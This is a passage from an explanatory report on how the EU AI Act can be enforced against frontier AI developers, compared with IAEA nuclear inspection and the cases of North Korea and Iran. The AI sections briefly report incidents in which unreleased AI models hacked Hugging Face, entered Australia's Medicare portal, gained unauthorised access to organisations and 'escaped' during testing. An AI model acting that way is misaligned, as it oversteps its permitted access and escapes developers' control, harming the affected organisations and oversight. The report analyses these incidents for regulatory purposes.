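The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover is more. The Commission must hear the company before fining it and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

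A company earning several billion euros a year in Europe might prefer to pay €600 million and keep selling its model. The Commission could open another case, but article 101 provides no daily penalty for refusing to withdraw a model. The AI Office has stronger powers over a finished system, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. EU product-safety law, which the Act applies to such systems, lets regulators have a website blocked as a last resort against a serious risk.

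### Which powers apply, and how the Commission has used them

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

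The July 2026 amendments barely changed these duties or the fines for breaking them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. The new dates are December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It added the ban on tools for making non-consensual sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

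The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their article 55 duties.

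In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. The requests followed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

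A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that it had done so or fined a model provider under the Act. Four months is a short time for such a case; the Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act.

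The duty to report incidents has already caused confusion. OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face hack. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the EU AI Act may not have required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI agent that breaks into a server and copies a few files might cause none of these.

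The AI Office also has limited staff to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the office's safety unit at just over 40 people. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently verify figures such as compute use.

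### Military systems and models that never go on sale

The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system built only for the Pentagon is therefore exempt, however dangerous it is, but a developer cannot exempt its public chatbot by also selling it to an army.

The research exclusion in Article 2(8) matters more for frontier AI. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Leading laboratories hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered Australia's Medicare portal. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that the EU's legislators had finished models in mind, whereas the models that escaped during the summer were still in testing.

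The Commission could reply that the research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which arguably includes running an agent with a live internet connection. OpenAI could again answer that it never planned such a test. The Commission could also point out that article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's "development", and that they must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before training ends. However, the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so this argument is reasonable for a model intended for release but weak for one that will never go on sale. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

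OpenAI is certainly a provider of its public models, so the Commission can still ask how it secures and monitors them, and the answers may reveal a lot about its unreleased models.

A developer might also use a finished model only inside the company, for example to write code and run experiments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. At first sight, then, the Act covers a frontier model that only the developer's staff use.

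But the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU, including the company's own use there. The Act would probably apply if engineers in a Dublin office worked with the model, but probably not if the company limited access to its staff in San Francisco, which it could do in an afternoon by changing permissions.

The EU ran into a similar problem in 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic went more slowly. The Commission had already met Anthropic four or five times, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, and in May its officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Anthropic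 eventually offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports Regnier as saying that from August the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. That would be a sound legal position if Anthropic had at least one commercial customer for Mythos in the EU, but otherwise the Commission would probably still need Anthropic to agree.

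### Companies that stay away or refuse to pay

Developers have delayed or withheld products in the EU before. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. A company that keeps its models out of the EU loses European revenue but avoids the duties on model providers. Its models can still put Europeans at risk, since an agent running in California can attack a server in Frankfurt whether or not its developer has customers in Germany.

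If a company that sells in the EU refuses to pay a fine, the Commission can enforce its decision through the courts of the member states. The courts can seize the company's bank accounts or office buildings, and probably also money that European customers owe it. This should work against Google or Microsoft, which have large businesses in Europe. The Commission would need help from American courts to collect from an American firm with no assets in Europe, and would probably not get it.

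Between 2022 and 2024, French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €95 million under the EU's data protection law. Clearview had no European office, argued that the law did not apply to it, and has given no public sign of paying. A frontier developer would find such fines harder to ignore, because it needs large business customers, and they are unlikely to buy from a supplier that openly defies their regulators.

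### Whether EU rules become global practice

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". If a company cannot afford to leave the EU market, and making a separate European version of its product would be expensive, it may follow the EU's rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply. Many countries have modelled privacy laws on the EU's.

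Frontier models fit this theory quite well. Training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, and the results of a safety test on a model that OpenAI sells in Paris also apply to the same model in Chicago. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the Act's duties, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

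But a signature does not prove that the EU changed a company's behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and might have tested their models in much the same way without it. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Many of the Act's other requirements are easy to limit to Europe. A company can label AI-generated images or switch off a feature only for European users, just as Google and Meta delayed whole products there. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for training and testing, and much weaker for how a product looks and what it can do.

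The US government objects to the EU regulating American companies. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules, and that spring his administration pressed the Commission to drop the code of practice. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer, as a possible target. If the Commission ordered an American model off the market, it would have to expect retaliation against European businesses unrelated to AI.

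The pressure has had mixed results so far. The EU still published the code and kept the duties on frontier models when it postponed other parts of the Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). American objections may be one reason the Commission has only asked questions about the summer's incidents, though it would normally start with questions anyway.

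The EU also wants other governments to accept common rules. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. The EU had not persuaded Trump by late November 2026, but it hoped the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress would make an agreement easier.

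## How nuclear inspectors gain access to a country

Nuclear inspectors get into a country because its government has agreed by treaty to admit them, whereas the European Commission can question foreign AI developers because they want to sell in Europe. The inspectors work for the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. The agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn the uranium and plutonium in their civil nuclear industries into bombs.

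### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

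| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help other states to get them | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Have no duty to accept inspection | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Keep the right to civil nuclear energy and must help to spread it | The same |
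| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |

A country that gives up nuclear weapons wants evidence that its neighbours have done so too, and it can hardly demand that they accept inspections while refusing them itself. Trade is another reason to accept inspections. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids every party to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards cover the material. A government that wanted to import reactor fuel would therefore probably have to admit inspectors anyway. West Germany and Japan also had American military protection, so they had less need for their own nuclear weapons.

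In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a rule that subjected only countries without nuclear weapons to inspection, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. They feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. The United States responded by offering to open civil facilities of its own to inspectors, under an agreement that took effect in 1980. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made similar offers.

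These offers did little to address the larger complaint, which is about article VI. The article sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it, and more than fifty years later all five states still have nuclear weapons.

### From the declaration to the yearly conclusion

Inspectors gain access through a country's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not through the treaty alone. Each non-nuclear-weapon state has to conclude such an agreement, based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country or under its control elsewhere, whether or not the government has declared it. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains how the inspections work.

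The government must first send the agency a list of all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies the design of each facility, which the agency uses to divide the facility into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The government then reports each month's changes, and the agency compares these reports with those from other countries. If Canada reports a shipment of uranium to South Korea, South Korea should report receiving it.

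The operator periodically counts its whole stock of nuclear material, and inspectors check the count. At most reactors this is fairly simple because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. A plant that handles powder or liquid is harder to check, so inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent them from opening it. Electronic seals record each opening, and some can transmit the record to Vienna if the government allows it. Cameras and radiation detectors can show fuel leaving a reactor. A broken seal does not prove theft, since a worker may have cut it by accident or in an emergency, but inspectors usually have to measure the contents again.

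For a routine inspection, the agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some of these inspections without notice. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see only the records that the agreement covers. The government can also refuse a particular inspector.

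The agreement also limits the amount of inspection. A reactor need not accept more than 50 person-days a year, each being one inspector's visit of up to eight hours. For a plant handling plutonium, the maximum is 30 times the square root of its stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but this maximum is never set below 450 person-days. A plant that processes 400 kg a year could therefore receive up to 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors on 300 days.

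Inspectors can also wipe walls and equipment with ultra-clean cotton cloths. Laboratories then examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a government has declared that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5%, and a particle is 60% enriched, the government has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from its previous owner. Inspectors work in pairs and first take a sample from themselves to rule out contamination from their own clothes.

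Once a year the agency evaluates everything it knows about each country, including satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. It reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. It cannot draw a conclusion without enough evidence, and it warned Iran of this in January 2026, when it lacked reports and access (IAEA, 2026).

### How much material matters, and how soon

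The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. For uranium, it depends on how enriched the material is. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

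The detection goals below come from the 2001 edition of the glossary. At the time, the IAEA applied them to countries where it had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities. It now sets more of its targets country by country.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
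| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is a plausible figure for a first weapon. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build one with much less. If they are right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

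The agency's goal of detecting missing separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium within a month is also too slow. A government that has plutonium metal and has prepared everything else could make the weapon components in ten days. That estimate excludes transport and final assembly, but the gap is still worrying.

Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they take a random sample. The 2001 IAEA Safeguards Glossary gives two standard targets for the chance of detecting a diversion, 90% and 20%. Even at 20%, a state that tries five times has about a 67% chance of being caught, if the risk on each attempt is independent.

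### A material balance that fails to close

Suppose that a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. Its operator draws up the following account for the year.

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Stock at the last count | 120 kg |
| Received since then | + 400 kg |
| Shipped since then | − 390 kg |
| Stock that should be there | 130 kg |
| Stock that the new count finds | 121 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 9 kg |

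The material unaccounted for is MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the beginning stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the ending stock. The missing 9 kg is more than one significant quantity.

Some difference is normal, because no instrument measures powder perfectly. For this type of plant, the IAEA expects a standard measurement uncertainty of 0.5%, or 2 kg on 400 kg. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the apparent loss should exceed 3.3 kg only one time in twenty. A gap of 9 kg is 4.5 times the expected uncertainty, so measurement error alone is extremely unlikely to explain it.

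The inspectors would look for mistakes in the records, compare the shipments with the customers' measurements and check for powder stuck in pipes and filters. If the operator cleaned the filters and recovered 6 kg of the missing 9 kg, measurement error could explain the remaining 3 kg. If nobody could account for the 9 kg, the agency would treat it as a possible sign of diversion.

A government could try to avoid detection by removing only 3 kg a year, which is within the normal error. The agency therefore also adds up the gaps from successive years. If the yearly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the limit for two years is about 4.7 kg. The total gap after the second year would be 6 kg, which exceeds that limit.

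This method works much less well at a very large plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The expected uncertainty there is 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities, so a yearly balance could not reveal the loss of one (8 kg). Inspectors at such plants have to calculate balances far more often, watch the process continuously and rely more on cameras and sealed instruments. Even then, they can offer less certainty than at a reactor where they count fuel assemblies.

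### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these checks begin with what the government has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive agreement from 1972. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and accounted for the declared reactor fuel there.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and sent the IAEA to find and dismantle it. Inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnets. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had also been developing centrifuges and designing a weapon. It had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

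After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq even began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. Wartime bombing interrupted the work. The inspectors had accounted for the fuel correctly, but they would have had very little warning.

Iraq's agreement also covered undeclared material, so the failure was not simply a gap in the law. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" at undeclared sites, but it had to consult the government first and needed some reason to suspect a particular building. Before 1991, it made little use of satellite images or foreign intelligence that might have pointed to Iraq's secret sites. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the period before 1991 as a distinct stage of safeguards, later replaced by approaches that consider a country's nuclear activities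 as a whole.

The agency first used the powers it already had. In 1992 the Board approved a rule requiring governments to provide design information for a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to use environmental sampling routinely. But it needed governments' consent to get more information and visit more places, so in 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol.

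### What the Additional Protocol adds

A country that accepts the Additional Protocol must describe much more of its nuclear industry. Its declarations cover uranium mines, research on enrichment that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. The first declaration is due within 180 days, followed by yearly updates and quarterly reports on exports. To hide a programme like Iraq's, a country would have to keep it out of all these records, which the agency could compare with other countries' trade data.

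Inspectors also gain "complementary access". They can visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material, and can ask to visit other places to resolve a question or inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting, or less in exceptional cases. This would have made it much harder for Iraq to secretly use the buildings next to the ones inspectors visited at Tuwaitha.

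The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. They must give reasons for a visit, and the protocol forbids them to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The government can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, which might mean covering a control panel, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. If it cannot provide access to some places outside nuclear sites, it may propose another way to satisfy the agency. The Board must approve the sampling of air, soil and water across a whole region before inspectors can ask for it.

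South Korea's experience is some evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, the government told the agency that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. It is hard to know whether a government determined to build a bomb would have been as frank.

The NPT requires a comprehensive agreement, but most governments do not think it requires the Additional Protocol. A country can therefore refuse the protocol without breaking the treaty. The table compares the main arrangements.

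| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol | Voluntary offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states that accept it | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| Normal access | Strategic points at declared facilities, and their records | Also any place on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere | Civil facilities that the agency selects from the state's list |
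| Notice | 24 hours or a week, with some unannounced visits | Usually 24 hours for the extra access, or two hours during a visit to the same site | Usually similar to a comprehensive agreement |
| Best yearly conclusion | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | Selected material stayed under safeguards or left as the agreement allows |

Under a voluntary offer, a nuclear-weapon state decides which facilities the agency can choose to inspect, and leaves out military ones. These states have also signed additional protocols, but each chose which measures to accept. The agency has little reason to spend much time there, since these states can lawfully make bombs from material they never offered for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular facilities and materials.

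### How many countries the agency covers

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had the Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, in many cases because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. By June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 countries with safeguards agreements and 144 with additional protocols. Six of the 144 had no comprehensive agreement.

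At the end of 2024, only four countries without nuclear weapons had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*). Guinea and Somalia have since brought both an agreement and an additional protocol into force, according to an EU statement to the IAEA Board in June 2026.

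Some agreements provide very little access. Countries with almost no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the agreement's procedures. Under the original version, a government does not have to send an initial list of its nuclear material or admit inspectors. The Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and changed the standard text, but 15 countries still had the old version in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

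Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities that year at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency's regular budget for this work was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or a little over €100,000 per location. This budget also covers the laboratories, the equipment and the analysts in Vienna.

### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

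If inspectors find a problem, the agency first asks the government to explain it. Many problems turn out to be late reports or accounting mistakes. If the explanation is not good enough, the agency can ask for more documents, more measurements or a special inspection. If the matter is urgent, the Board can tell the government to act immediately.

Article XII of the agency's founding statute governs more serious cases. Inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the country has broken its safeguards agreement, it must call on the government to correct the breach and report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the comprehensive agreement, the Board can also report a country to the Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, so it does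 not have to prove that the government is building a bomb.

No country has a veto on the Board, which normally needs only a simple majority for such a decision. But its members are governments, which use their discretion. South Korea's secret experiments had enriched some uranium to 77%, close to weapons grade, and the Board expressed serious concern in November 2004. It made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the country to the Council. Its members could point to the tiny quantities and South Korea's cooperation, though they might have treated a less popular government more harshly.

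The agency's own penalties are weak. If a country does not correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board can reduce or suspend the assistance it receives through the agency and ask it to return material and equipment supplied that way. The agency's members can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, such as its vote. The agency cannot fine the government, seize its uranium or close a plant. A country with its own uranium and engineers could continue without the agency's help.

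Anything stronger depends on other governments or the Security Council. In June 2011 the Board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against. They could not block the report, but both have a veto in the Council, which took no action against Syria over the reactor.

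## What happens when a state refuses inspection, leaves the treaty or never joins

North Korea went further than Syria. It refused an inspection, became the only party ever to announce that it was leaving the NPT, and later exploded six nuclear devices. Iran is still a party but keeps inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons.

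### North Korea refuses an inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Inspectors who started work that year compared the plutonium North Korea had declared with the nuclear waste at its Yongbyon complex. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) explains that the two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to store waste, but North Korea refused, saying they were military installations.

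In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. According to a United Nations account, the Council adopted a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution only called upon North Korea to comply. *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, reports that most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree.

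North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. The Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

The United States was preparing to attack the Yongbyon site when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and found the government willing to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities while inspectors monitored them, and the United States promised fuel oil and help with two modern power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and restrained the programme more successfully than anything else has. It came from a bargain with the United States after the Board and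 the Council had both failed to make North Korea comply.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.

### Whether North Korea validly left the treaty

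Article X of the NPT allows a party to leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would withdraw the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

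Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thinks the withdrawal may have been valid even if that argument is wrong. North Korea's stated reason was an American threat to its security, and article X lets each party judge such reasons for itself. Customary law may require it to judge in good faith, but the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to check. Kirgis also reads the notice period as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. A state that breaks the promise might owe reparation to anyone it harms but still have left the treaty.

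Japan took the opposite view in April 2003, according to VOA, holding that the treaty still bound North Korea because North Korea had not followed the withdrawal procedure. A year later Germany proposed that a state in breach of the treaty should not be able to leave it. That rule would have applied to North Korea, but article X contains no such exception. The objection about notice also weakens with time, since the three-month notice period had ended by 10 April 2003 however it is counted.

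The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party, so if the withdrawal was valid, the IAEA lost its right of access at the same time.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the drafters foresaw this danger and required notice to the Security Council so that it could respond and, if a withdrawal threatened the peace, delay or forbid it. When Brazil complained during the negotiations that this would limit the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed. The argument is legally persuasive, since the Council's powers do not depend on the NPT. But the Acronym Institute records that in 2003 China and Russia blocked even a Council statement.

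### Sanctions without their investigators

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed binding sanctions five days later. North Korea tested again in 2009, in 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports. Inspectors had returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them in 2009 and has admitted none since.

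The sanctions made North Korea's nuclear programme more expensive without stopping it. Outside estimates in 2025 put the country's arsenal at about 50 warheads. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs from North Korean state media. The plant has room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges (ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026)). The agency can still learn a good deal from outside the country, but it cannot measure the uranium.

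From 2009 a panel of eight experts investigated how North Korea evaded UN sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia called the sanctions outdated and the panel biased, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American delegate replied that the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's government believed that Russia was getting North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, and its delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

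Russia had a reasonable complaint that the sanctions on North Korea had no end date and had not achieved disarmament, but that is an argument for changing the sanctions and hardly a reason to stop investigating violations. Russia could end the UN panel that investigated them because the panel's mandate needed regular renewal. The sanctions themselves remain in force. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority.

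### Iran refuses from inside the treaty

Iran hid enrichment work from the IAEA for almost two decades before an opposition group exposed some of it in 2002. Inspectors' access has since grown and shrunk with Iran's relations with the West.

| Date | What happened | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol |
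| July 2015 | Iran and six powers agree to limit its programme in return for sanctions relief | Inspectors gain wide access and watch enrichment continuously |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement and restores its own sanctions | Access continues |
| February 2021 | Iran again stops applying the protocol | Inspectors lose the centrifuge workshops and undeclared sites |
| June 2025 | The Board finds non-compliance; Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | The agency withdraws all its inspectors |
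| September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on steps to resume inspections; UN sanctions return | No access to the bombed sites |
| November 2025 | The Board demands information, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day | No access to the bombed sites |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | Verification stops, then resumes only at the Bushehr power plant |

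The Security Council first asked Iran to stop enriching uranium and then, from December 2006, imposed sanctions in four resolutions, but Iran continued to enrich. American and European measures against its banks and oil exports did more economic damage than the UN sanctions, and many observers credit them with bringing Iran to the 2015 agreement, which limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. After the United States left the agreement, Iran gradually exceeded these limits and by 2021 was enriching to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons.

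On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The Board had not authorised force and had no power to do so. It also had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

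### The dispute over the sanctions that came back

The Security Council had endorsed the 2015 agreement in resolution 2231, which included an unusual mechanism called snapback. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council that another was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member could use its veto to ensure their return but not to prevent it.

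France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that they were starting the process to restore UN sanctions on Iran. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September, when it was still 27 September in New York.

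Iran, Russia and China hold that the sanctions did not return. They argue that the United States broke the agreement first and that the Europeans then failed to deliver the promised economic benefits, so the Europeans had no right to complain. On their view, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the remaining restrictions. The Europeans answer that they had stayed in the agreement and that Iran had enriched far beyond its limits. The Europeans seem to have the better reading, because the resolution does not require the complaining state to have a clean record. But Russia and China are among Iran's most important partners, and the sanctions will be much weaker if neither enforces them.

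The IAEA has followed the European view in practice. At the Board's request, its reports again cover Iran's compliance with the resolutions adopted from 2006 to 2010.

### What inspectors can see in Iran now

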